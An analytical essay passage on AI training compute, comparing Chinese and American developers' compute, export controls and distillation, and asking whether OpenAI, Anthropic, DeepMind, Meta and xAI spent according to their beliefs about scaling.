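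*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies about three times V3's training compute. Compute grew about 2.1x a year between the V3 and V4 technical reports. The rate is about 3x a year when measured from DeepSeek-V2, because V3 followed V2 so quickly.

Moonshot has scaled up faster. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the company trained K2 with 32 billion active parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on about 15 trillion more, which roughly doubled the total. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 104 billion active parameters for K3. The range in the table assumes that K3 was trained on between 15.5 trillion tokens, like K2, and 33 trillion, like V4-Pro. Moonshot's largest run would then have grown 3.3x to 6.9x in a year, partly because the company was catching up from a low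 starting point.

Z.ai's training compute may have fallen. *GLM-5* (2026) gives the model's size as 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. With 15.5 to 33 trillion training tokens, GLM-5 used less compute than GLM-4 had two years earlier. It would have needed 50 trillion tokens to match GLM-4's compute.

By the end of 2024, ByteDance had trained Doubao-pro with half the compute of Gemini Ultra, then the largest American training run with a published compute figure. Half a year later, Grok-4 used about 20 times as much compute as Doubao-pro. By a rough estimate, GPT-6 Astra used 40 to 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 20 to 100 times as much as Kimi K3. But ByteDance and Alibaba have released other models since 2024, so this comparison may miss the largest Chinese training run of 2026.

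In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically. It also warned that the largest runs don't always produce the best models. It suspected that Doubao-pro and the recent Grok models were inefficient for their size.

### Export controls and the date of the slowdown

The US first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a year after growth slowed in Epoch AI's trend, or longer under the alternative fit, which dates the slowdown to April 2021. The controls therefore can't have caused the initial slowdown. The end of catch-up growth is a more likely cause, as it was for language models in general.

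The controls could still have slowed growth further. Epoch AI allowed at most one bend per trend, so its method couldn't detect a second slowdown after October 2022.

Any effect of the restrictions would also have come late. Nvidia made the H800 to comply with the first rules and could sell it in China until the US tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek was still using H800s the following year to train V3. It used only 2,048, an eighth as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, so the performance of the permitted chips doesn't explain why the run was so small.

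The restrictions matter more once American developers replace their H100s with GB200s, because a developer without the faster chips needs more chips to get the same growth in compute. The rules have changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the US restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Moonshot tested K3 on H200s in July 2026, but the test doesn't show how many it had or whether they were in China.

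### Domestic chips and rented capacity

Wu, Denain and Ho's best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) examines their evidence, which comes from advertisements by six companies. ByteDance was hiring engineers for Nvidia's software and also favoured applicants who knew the Chinese Ascend and Cambricon chips. Z.ai advertised that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on domestic chips, but the model has only 16 billion parameters.

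Huawei's Pangu Ultra is an exception, trained on Huawei's own Ascend chips with more than three times DeepSeek-V3's compute. So large training runs on Chinese hardware were possible by early 2025, at least for the company that makes the chips.

According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, others haven't followed because US controls on chipmaking equipment make production at scale more expensive, and because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Domestic chips can still help training indirectly, since each one that serves customers can free an Nvidia chip for a training run.

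Smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad would make the gap in usable compute smaller than the gap in legal purchases, but there is too little evidence to say by how much. Wu and colleagues found no mention of foreign cloud capacity in the job postings, which is only weak evidence that none was used, because a company has little reason to advertise it. They did find that Moonshot was renting cloud capacity and that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot were hiring people to build or run their own data centres.

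### Whether money or chips is the main limit

Chinese start-ups have much less money than their American competitors. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 and had annual recurring revenue of over $200 million. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter was about five times what Moonshot raised. Chinese developers also charge less. A million output tokens cost $0.87 from DeepSeek V4 and $15 from K3, compared with $50 from Anthropic's Claude Fable.

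A single final training run is still affordable. At DeepSeek-V3's efficiency and assumed GPU rental price, pre-training K3 would have cost roughly $16–33 million. But Moonshot received its new funding only two months before K3, probably too late to affect the size of that run.

Chinese developers mostly name compute as their main limit. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called it the most significant disadvantage at a summit in January 2026. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, he said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much. Alibaba is one of China's richest technology companies, so a lack of start-up funding can't explain its shortage of compute. Fortune reports that Moonshot's president has also said the company can't simply scale up its compute, though that could refer to money as well as chips.

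Moonshot's experience after K3's launch points more clearly to a hardware shortage. It had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked compute, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. That shortage doesn't establish what limited its earlier training runs.

The evidence suggests that a lack of money held back the start-ups throughout, while restricted chip supply became more important from 2024 and also affected the large companies. The evidence isn't good enough to show how much of the gap each factor caused. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is much less certain about the longer term, when Chinese chip production could catch up.

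### Why the capability gap is smaller

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. DeepSeek itself estimates that V4-Pro trails by about 3 to 6 months on reasoning tests.

A lag of a few months sounds too small for a tenfold difference in compute. If the leader's training compute grows 4x a year, it increases only about 2.2-fold in seven months:

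4^(7/12) ≈ 2.2

A follower with a tenth of the leader's current compute therefore has to be about 4.5 times as efficient as the leader was seven months earlier, and a follower with a twentieth has to be about nine times as efficient.

Some of that efficiency comes from the followers' own research. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch announcement for the model, claims K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as K2 did. But the leaders also improve their methods and can copy published ones, so such gains don't necessarily give Chinese developers a relative advantage.

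Learning from released models helps followers more. After OpenAI demonstrated reasoning models with o1, several laboratories produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of its speculative estimate for o1. A follower can also train on a leading model's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

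The size of the saving depends on what the benchmark measures. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the small model scored 92.8% on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97.3%. On difficult science questions, it scored 49.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%. Comparisons of the largest models may also depend on what is measured. Moonshot's K3 scored 57.1 on Artificial Analysis's index of benchmarks, just behind Claude Fable 5 at 59.9, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Yet Moonshot acknowledges a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best American models.

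Models trained with less compute may also need more of it at inference, which would offset some of the savings. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that K3 cost $0.94 per benchmark task, almost as much as GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a competitor, called it "very token hungry". Prices include profit margins, so they don't measure compute directly, but they suggest that K3's advantage per task is much smaller than its low training compute implies.

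If the token assumptions are right, K3 shows that a developer can build a highly capable model with roughly GPT-4's training compute, but not that anyone could have done so first. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and the gains that take followers the least compute depend on someone else having trained those models.

Chinese developers haven't concluded that scale is unnecessary either. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Moonshot argues in its K3 technical report that open models have relied too heavily on better post-training while staying at around a trillion parameters, and that they will fall further behind unless they also scale up pre-training. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2. Bank of America analysts, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot releases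 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3* (2026), attributed K3's gains to large-scale pre-training combined with architectural changes.

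## What developers believed about scaling and what they spent

The leaders of the large US developers agree that more compute improves models, but few have claimed that scaling alone will lead to AGI. These two beliefs, and the separate belief that AGI will come soon, give developers different reasons to spend. If more compute only improves models, a developer should buy as much as its future customers will pay for. If scaling alone will lead to AGI, it makes sense to spend far ahead of revenue, and if AGI is also close, to do so quickly.

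### OpenAI's emails from 2016 to 2018

The best evidence of what OpenAI's founders believed is a set of their emails that OpenAI (2024) published during the dispute with Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who later sued the company. OpenAI selected the emails to show that Musk had supported turning the non-profit into a business, and it blacked out parts of them. But the founders wrote them to each other years before the lawsuit, and some of their forecasts were badly wrong, so the emails are more revealing than most public statements.

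In February 2016, Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing. He wrote that large clusters were well worth having, but "they play a less important role" than ideas. He thought computers might also be too slow, but that it was impossible to tell.

OpenAI had little money for hardware at the time. It had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. Fortune (2024) reports that Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million while OpenAI was a non-profit. In September 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, according to a draft agreement reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

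Sutskever changed his mind about hardware in 2017, while OpenAI was training a system to play Dota 2. Previously, a large cluster could run many experiments at once but couldn't finish a single large one any faster. New methods let researchers spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, so an experiment 100 times larger could finish in about the same time. In June, Sutskever wrote that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that a competitive laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months.

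In July he sent Musk a longer plan, under the heading "The business of building AGI". He proposed that OpenAI go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and another $5–6 million to run over the next year. He estimated that Google Brain, then Google's main AI laboratory alongside DeepMind, had about 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially each year, but he saw reason to believe that AGI would take less than $10 billion in total hardware.

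Sutskever wrote that several key ideas were still missing, including how a system could apply what it had learned in one area to another, and how it could discover underlying causes as a scientist does. In this respect his view differed from the later scaling hypothesis. He compared computers to particle accelerators, which don't produce theories of physics but are needed to test them. He expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days.

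He also thought AGI could arrive as early as 2023 to 2025. He estimated that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough compute to produce it, given the right algorithm, and that finding that algorithm would take another two to four years.

Along with his $10 billion estimate, Sutskever forecast that deep-learning hardware would become 10 times faster every year for the next four to five years, or 10,000 times faster after four. The chips used for the largest models have improved by only about 1.41x a year since 2018, or about fourfold over four years. Developers had to make up for the slower progress with more chips and longer runs, both of which cost money.

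OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, which took its total past $10 billion. It had not claimed to have built AGI by then. The comparison with Sutskever's estimate is rough, because his estimate was only for hardware, while rent also covers electricity and the cloud company's profit.

### From millions to billions a year

In a separate 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that it had realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year. The emails from that year are less definite. Sutskever's July plan called for exponential growth and mentioned $10 billion as an upper limit, but he requested at most $18 million for the following year.

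OpenAI's plans had grown by January 2018, when Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that it needed to build custom AI chips and a massive data centre within three years. He thought self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing with each other, was a credible path to AGI, and that deep learning had only a few limitations left to overcome. He also reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. The belief that AGI was near had therefore become a way to raise money before OpenAI had a product to sell.

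Musk was more concerned about Google. He wrote in January 2018 that without "immediate and dramatic action", everyone except Google would become irrelevant. That December, after leaving OpenAI's board, he put OpenAI's chance of remaining relevant without a dramatic change at 0%. He wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He argued for spending because a rival had more resources, a reason that would have applied whether or not scaling alone led to AGI.

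OpenAI set up a capped-profit company in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year. By then, OpenAI was already changing its approach. Sam Altman told Musk in December 2018 that after one more Dota tournament, the team would consider that line of reinforcement learning complete. He described fast progress on language and hoped for "a good dialogue bot" the following year. OpenAI still believed it needed more compute after this change of method, and it held that belief before its best-known evidence about language models appeared in 2020.

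### The scaling laws and GPT-3

In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws for language models. GPT-3 followed in May. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gives the formula for its prediction error:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, so the formula gives an error of 1.73. Ten times as much compute would lower the error by about 10%. A thousand times GPT-3's compute, which Gwern considered for a hypothetical GPT-4, would lower it to 1.24. The real GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, for which the formula gives 1.42.

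These gains look small, but GPT-3 also had abilities that the error score didn't predict. It could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI hadn't designed it to. Gwern had expected the gains from scale to weaken by about 100 billion parameters, but they continued to GPT-3's 175 billion. He took this to suggest that much larger models would keep gaining abilities, although nobody could say which ones.

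Gwern somewhat overstates the improvement in prediction, writing that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's error. That comparison uses base-2 logarithms for GPT-2 and natural logarithms for GPT-3. With natural logarithms for both, the error fell by about a quarter, from about 2.30 to 1.73.

GPT-3 was also cheap to train. Gwern puts the cost at about $5 million, or 0.5% of Microsoft's investment the year before. Other large companies could easily have afforded it. Gwern quotes Sutskever's explanation that neural networks had been held back because researchers lacked data, compute, and the "conviction" that existing methods would work if made large enough.

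### Gwern's comparison of the laboratories

Gwern argued in 2020 that OpenAI differed from its rivals mainly in its conviction that the scaling hypothesis was true. OpenAI was betting on the hypothesis as a start-up would, and had changed its legal structure to pay for that bet because, unlike DeepMind, it had no rich parent company.

DeepMind held what Gwern called the "weak scaling hypothesis". It expected AGI to need large amounts of compute and a set of separate algorithms that researchers would have to invent and refine one at a time, roughly as if reproducing the parts of a mammal's brain. Google Brain was too focused on short-term products to spend heavily on such a speculative idea. Gwern dismissed Facebook's laboratory, FAIR, as uninterested.

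These were outside judgements, based on what the laboratories had published and what researchers said in public. If the judgements were right, and belief in scaling determined how fast compute grew, OpenAI's training compute should have grown fastest over the next few years. The table compares Gwern's descriptions with the largest published training runs, measured in FLOP.

| Developer | Gwern's view in 2020 | End of 2020 | End of 2022 | Growth over two years |
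|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Betting on the scaling hypothesis | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 8x |
| Google and DeepMind | Too practical, or looking for the right algorithms | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 25x |
| Meta | Uninterested | 2.1 × 10²² | 4.3 × 10²³ | 20x |

Training compute grew faster at the two companies that supposedly didn't believe in scaling than at OpenAI, partly because the period starts just after GPT-3 and ends shortly before GPT-4. Over the longer period from the end of 2019 to May 2024, all three companies' largest runs grew at about 4x a year. OpenAI's belief in scaling helps explain why it was the first to train a language model on GPT-3's scale, but it doesn't give a reason to expect OpenAI's compute to grow faster than its rivals' afterwards.

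The other laboratories also changed their minds sooner than Gwern expected. In the 2020 essay, Gwern thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would change many organizations' research philosophies. In a 2022 follow-up, Gwern wrote that several had trained their own versions, Facebook was releasing one publicly, and DeepMind and Google Brain were now prioritizing scaling. Researchers had begun to treat the result as obvious. Once OpenAI had published GPT-3, competitors could copy it even if they hadn't believed in scaling before.

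### OpenAI's plans after GPT-4

In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in Cambridge that the company would keep pushing large language models, but that he thought reaching AGI would require another breakthrough. OpenAI's computing fleet grew about 17-fold over the next two years.

In a February 2025 essay, Altman gave a different reason for spending. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which would mean that each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. He argued that the economic value of each step rises even faster than its cost, so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

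Whether this holds depends on demand. If one step requires ten times the compute and the price of compute stays the same, the improved model must be worth at least ten times as much to keep the return on spending from falling. A scaling law can't show that it will be. Altman's argument can hold even if scaling alone doesn't produce AGI, as long as better models continue to have much more valuable uses.

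OpenAI's spending in 2025 fit this argument better than its largest training runs did. In July, Altman said the company would bring more than a million GPUs online by the end of the year. Transformer reports that OpenAI's deals for computing capacity could lead it to spend more than $1 trillion. But GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

Two former OpenAI employees publicly rejected the conclusion that the company had stopped believing in larger pre-training runs. Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer, wrote that pre-training was waiting for the gains from reasoning methods to slow down. Rohan Pandey, a former researcher, said people were giving up on pre-training before the new data centres had been built, and wrote "let the labs cook." Neither still had to justify the spending to investors, though both might have owned shares. Their explanation is consistent with the larger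 run for GPT-6 Astra a year later.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders came from the group at OpenAI that had worked on scaling. They include several researchers behind the scaling-law and GPT-3 papers, and Dario Amodei, whom Gwern named along with Sutskever as a believer in the scaling hypothesis. Among the leaders of US developers, Amodei has come closest to endorsing the hypothesis. He has said that in 2017 he wrote an internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", arguing that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, such as compute, the amount and quality of data, and a training goal that can be scaled up.

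Amodei has also given one of the most specific forecasts. In a January 2025 essay, he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025 and nearly $19 billion in the first nine months of 2026. This was approaching the amount he had mentioned, although part of it went on serving customers.

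The essay was an argument for restricting chip exports to China, and a forecast that powerful AI was near strengthened it. Still, Anthropic's early finances are hard to explain without some belief of this kind. The revenue figures below come from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and the 2024 compute figure is based on press reports.

| Period | Revenue | Compute spending | Compute spending per dollar of revenue |
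|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $10.60 |
| 2024 | $386 million | About $2.5 billion | $6.50 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $7.33 billion | $1.60 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | $0.55 |

In 2023, Anthropic spent more than ten dollars on compute for every dollar it earned. Its investors were paying for future models, and Amodei's beliefs about scale were a large part of what the company could offer them. Investors did not have to believe in AGI to invest, since a much better commercial model would also have been valuable. Operating losses reached $2.98 billion in 2024 and $8.06 billion in 2025. By 2026, revenue exceeded compute spending, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to buy more chips, whatever its founders believed.

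According to thezvi, the core of the business plan in Anthropic's S-1, a filing for investors, is "closing the loop", or having AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Securities law discourages false claims in an S-1, but a company still chooses how to describe its prospects, and it has a legal reason to warn of every serious risk.

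Under that plan, progress may require new ideas as well as larger models, and AI is expected to find many of those ideas. This also takes a lot of compute, because both the AI systems doing the research and their experiments run on chips. The plan is consistent with Anthropic's shift in spending towards research and internal use. According to Transformer, Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told a podcast in 2025 that the company wanted to be sure of an algorithm before committing compute to a large run.

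In the filing, Anthropic also suggests a commercial opportunity worth $40 trillion, based on its estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Annual revenue of $400 billion, within the range Understanding AI estimates the company needs to recoup its commitments, would be 1% of that figure. The commitments could therefore pay off without AGI if AI took over or assisted with a small part of this work.

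The S-1 is less useful as evidence of how powerful the founders expect AI to become. In it, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). But thezvi thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Private papers like OpenAI's emails would be better evidence, but no comparable collection from Anthropic is public.

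### Google DeepMind

DeepMind has long treated compute and new ideas as complementary. Gwern noted that it would spend heavily on scale once it had found a method that could use it, as with the game-playing systems AlphaZero and AlphaStar. Sutskever's figures from 2017 fit this pattern. He estimated that DeepMind gave its researchers about 50 GPUs each for exploratory work but had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo, as many as he wanted for the whole of OpenAI.

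Google had enough hardware to train a model that needed as much compute as GPT-3, but it hadn't decided to give a language model that much. GPT-3 took only about three times as much compute as AlphaStar, which DeepMind had published about seven months earlier. Google changed course quickly after GPT-3, and by the end of 2021 its largest run had used more than six times as much compute as GPT-3. For a company that already had the chips, beliefs about scaling affected the share it gave to one run more than the total number it had.

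In late 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, still expected AGI to need both scaling and innovation, and said the laboratory split its effort about evenly between them. He thought developers should scale current systems as far as possible, because these would at least be a key part of AGI and might be all of it. But he thought one or two more breakthroughs were probably necessary.

DeepMind's compute was probably close to OpenAI's around that time, so there is no sign that Hassabis's doubts led to a much smaller budget. Searching for breakthroughs also takes compute, because researchers have to test new ideas at a reasonable scale.

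Google's total spending is even weaker evidence of what Hassabis believes. Alphabet raised its 2025 capital expenditure plan to $85 billion, according to Transformer, but the company also needed chips and buildings for its cloud customers, search and advertising.

### Meta

Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, rejected the scaling hypothesis for years while the company increased its training compute. In a 2022 paper, he argued that enlarging language models would not be enough to reach human-level intelligence. He thought AI would need an internal model of how the world works, so that it could plan and predict the results of its actions. He did not expect systems trained mainly to predict text to acquire one.

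LeCun did not deny that more compute improves a language model, so Meta could follow his view of AGI and still have good reasons to train larger models. His research group was also only one part of the company, and he did not control its budget. The compute used in Meta's largest training run grew about 90-fold between OPT-175B in May 2022 and Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controlled the company's spending and described it as a choice between two risks. In July 2024, he told investors that he would rather build capacity too early than too late, because new projects take a long time to set up. In a September 2025 podcast, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk.

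This argument doesn't require much confidence in scaling. Suppose Meta wastes $200 billion if powerful AI arrives late, and loses $1 trillion by being unprepared if it arrives early. Building early then has the lower expected cost if the chance of an early arrival exceeds one in six:

p × $1 trillion > (1 − p) × $200 billion

p > 1/6

The trillion-dollar loss is only an illustration, but it shows how someone who thinks AGI probably won't come soon could still choose to build early. Zuckerberg's statement to investors also served his need to defend rising costs.

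Meta changed course in 2025. Developers had responded coolly to its Llama 4 models in April, and Behemoth, the largest of them, was still unreleased. In June, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg wrote in July that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, was in sight. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start a company based on his own approach.

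Meta's stated beliefs became much more ambitious within a few months, but the effect is hard to see in its compute. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, its AI lab's fleet grew about as fast in 2025 as those of OpenAI and DeepMind. Meta must also have placed the orders for many of that year's chips before the reorganization. The clearest early sign was the money it spent on people and on Scale AI, since a company can hire researchers much faster than it can build data centres.

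### xAI

Musk told OpenAI that it needed billions of dollars a year, and a little over four years later, in 2023, he founded xAI and acted on that advice himself. By July 2025, xAI had trained Grok-4 for about $490 million, in probably the largest training run of its time. The run used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Transformer reports that some people thought xAI had reached 10²⁷ FLOP, twice that estimate, but calls the claim dubious.

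That month, Musk set a target of computing power equal to 50 million H100s within five years. This is about two and a half times the computing power of all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. From its own 0.64 million H100e at that date, xAI would need to grow at this rate to reach the target by July 2030:

(50 / 0.64)^(1/4.55) ≈ 2.6

Musk's target for xAI implies growth of 2.6x a year, slower than the 3.1x the company achieved in 2025. The target is still very ambitious because xAI would have to sustain that growth for almost five years, at a scale where it would compete with every other developer for chips and power. Musk announced the target publicly while xAI depended heavily on outside investors, so it was also part of his case for funding the company.

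The contracts to rent out Colossus are hard to reconcile with a belief that the developer with the most compute will win. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic expects SpaceX to finish delivering its rented capacity in December 2026. Google, the company Musk feared most in 2018, is another customer. If Musk thought scaling alone would soon produce AGI, he would expect renting chips to rivals to help them build it first.

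There are other possible explanations: SpaceX may have had more chips than xAI could use productively, or it may plan to spend the rent on a larger fleet later. The rental contracts also came around the time of SpaceX's stock market listing, when the company was telling investors about a total market worth $28.5 trillion, according to Mint. A signed contract with Anthropic was more certain income than future sales of Grok. Musk's decisions about chips in 2026 looked more like those of an infrastructure business than of a laboratory trying to reach AGI first.

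### Sutskever's later view

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a research company. In an interview with Dwarkesh in November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought AI was now returning to research, but with much larger computers, and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything by itself.

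This is close to what he wrote in 2016 and 2017, when he thought key ideas were missing and valued compute for helping researchers find them. He was most confident in scaling between then and 2025, when enlarging language models brought repeated successes. In 2025 he concluded that developers could no longer rely on scaling up a known recipe, not that compute had stopped mattering.

His new company also gives him an interest in this view, because it can't match its rivals' budgets. It had raised about $3 billion by the time of the interview, less than Anthropic spent on compute in the first quarter of 2026. Sutskever argued that the difference in research compute was smaller than it looked, since the large developers use much of their capacity to serve customers. They do, but OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025, which excludes serving customers, was still three times the total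 Safe Superintelligence had raised.

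## Whether belief in scaling explains the spending

Belief in scaling helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic bought large amounts of compute before they had customers to pay for it. It explains much less of the spending in 2025 and 2026, when Anthropic's customers wanted more capacity than the company had. Developers' orders are also poor evidence of what they believe, because a company that expects AGI and one that only expects good sales may buy the same number of chips.

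### Ordering capacity before demand is known

Developers order capacity a year or more before they know how much they will need. Suppose one of them is considering an extra gigawatt (GW). It expects to need the capacity with probability p, to gain G if it does, and to lose L if the chips sit idle. On average, the order pays if:

p × G > (1 − p) × L

Solving for p gives the probability above which the developer should order:

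p > L / (G + L)

In an invented example, a gigawatt in use earns $8 billion more than it costs, and an idle one loses $10 billion. The threshold for p is 10/18, or 0.56. If the gain rises to $12 billion, perhaps because the company can charge more for its models, the threshold falls to 10/22, or 0.45. A developer that puts p at 0.5 would order the gigawatt only in the second case, even though its view of AI is the same in both. It would also order at the original $8 billion if it raised p to 0.6. The same order can therefore result from either greater confidence or a higher expected gain.

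Belief in scaling can also reduce the loss a developer expects from unsold capacity, because the developer can use those chips to train models and will value that use highly. If the extra research were worth $4 billion, the loss on an unsold gigawatt would be $6 billion, and the threshold at the original gain would fall to 0.43. But renting the chips to a competitor for $4 billion would lower the threshold just as much, and a developer can do that whatever it thinks about scaling.

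This makes it hard to infer a developer's expectations from its investment. With a loss of $10 billion, the threshold is 0.67 if the gain is $5 billion and 0.33 if it is $20 billion. An outsider who doesn't know the gain can't tell whether the developer is very confident or fairly doubtful.

The formula also leaves out the risk of bankruptcy. If demand falls short, many gigawatts are likely to be idle at once. At $10 billion a year, a fixed five-year contract for one gigawatt costs $50 billion. Anthropic's $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026 would have paid for about 2.6 idle gigawatts over that term. If failure means bankruptcy, a company that places one order a year, each with an independent 90% chance of success, has only a 59% chance of surviving five years, even though each order may have an excellent average return.

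### Amodei's argument for restraint

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a developer can be right about AI progress and still go bankrupt. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he said at the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025 that he felt "really solid" about the technology but worried about companies that misjudged the timing of revenue. He said some competitors were "YOLOing", or taking reckless risks. But when asked whether AGI would need another major breakthrough, he replied, "I think scaling is going to get us there."

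Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, but Amodei couldn't say whether it would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026. He wanted to buy an amount of compute that Anthropic could be confident about even in the "10th percentile scenario", where revenue would be lower than in 90% of the outcomes it considered possible.

Amodei gave a more detailed example in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. If annualized revenue started at about $10 billion and grew tenfold each year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company that counted on this growth might order $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years. Amodei said the company would go bankrupt even if revenue reached $800 billion. With fivefold annual growth, revenue would be only $250 billion at the end of 2027.

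Amodei was more certain about the technology than about the revenue from it. He gave roughly even odds that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years, and at least 95% odds that it would exist within ten. But he thought revenue could take another year or two, and possibly as many as five, to reach trillions of dollars.

Patel objected that anyone who expected such AI so soon should want as much compute as possible. Human wages total about $50 trillion a year. If existing companies were slow to use the AI, it could start its own companies or work on better AI.

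In reply, Amodei pointed to diminishing returns. He imagined a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on research. Moving another $20 billion into research would increase research compute by only 1.4x. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, the illustrative value used earlier, that would cut the reducible part of the prediction error by about 1.7%. Amodei thought the money might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. When Patel said that a competitor might buy the larger amount, Amodei conceded that the competitor would gain something but said it might go bankrupt first.

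Patel said this caution would also suit someone who thought AI was ten years away from generating trillions of dollars. Amodei rejected that timeline and said he found it hard to imagine the revenue not arriving before 2030. But Patel's point explains why the contracts are weak evidence of belief in the technology. Someone who is sure of it but worried about adoption might sign much the same contracts as someone who doubts it.

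The higher a company's profit margin, the further its revenue can fall short of the forecast before it makes a loss. In Amodei's example, the $50 billion of compute that serves customers brings in $150 billion, so revenue could fall short by a third before the company made a loss. If the same compute brought in only $110 billion, a shortfall of just over 9% would wipe out the profit.

### OpenAI's reply

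In April 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo, which Kim reviewed, with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI said that compute now limited what AI companies could offer, and that its larger purchases spared customers the "costs of short-sightedness". It was planning for 30 GW by 2030 and expected Anthropic to have 7–8 GW at the end of 2027. Kim sided with OpenAI, partly because Claude was often unavailable. Axios reported that when Anthropic limited use during peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits.

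Later events supported OpenAI's claim that Anthropic had bought too little. Amodei had told Patel that Anthropic's purchases would not cover tenfold annual growth, and demand grew even faster. Growing tenfold a year from $9 billion at the end of 2025 would have brought Anthropic's annualized revenue to about $38 billion by the middle of the third quarter of 2026. Its actual revenue that quarter was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, well above Amodei's range of $20 billion to $50 billion.

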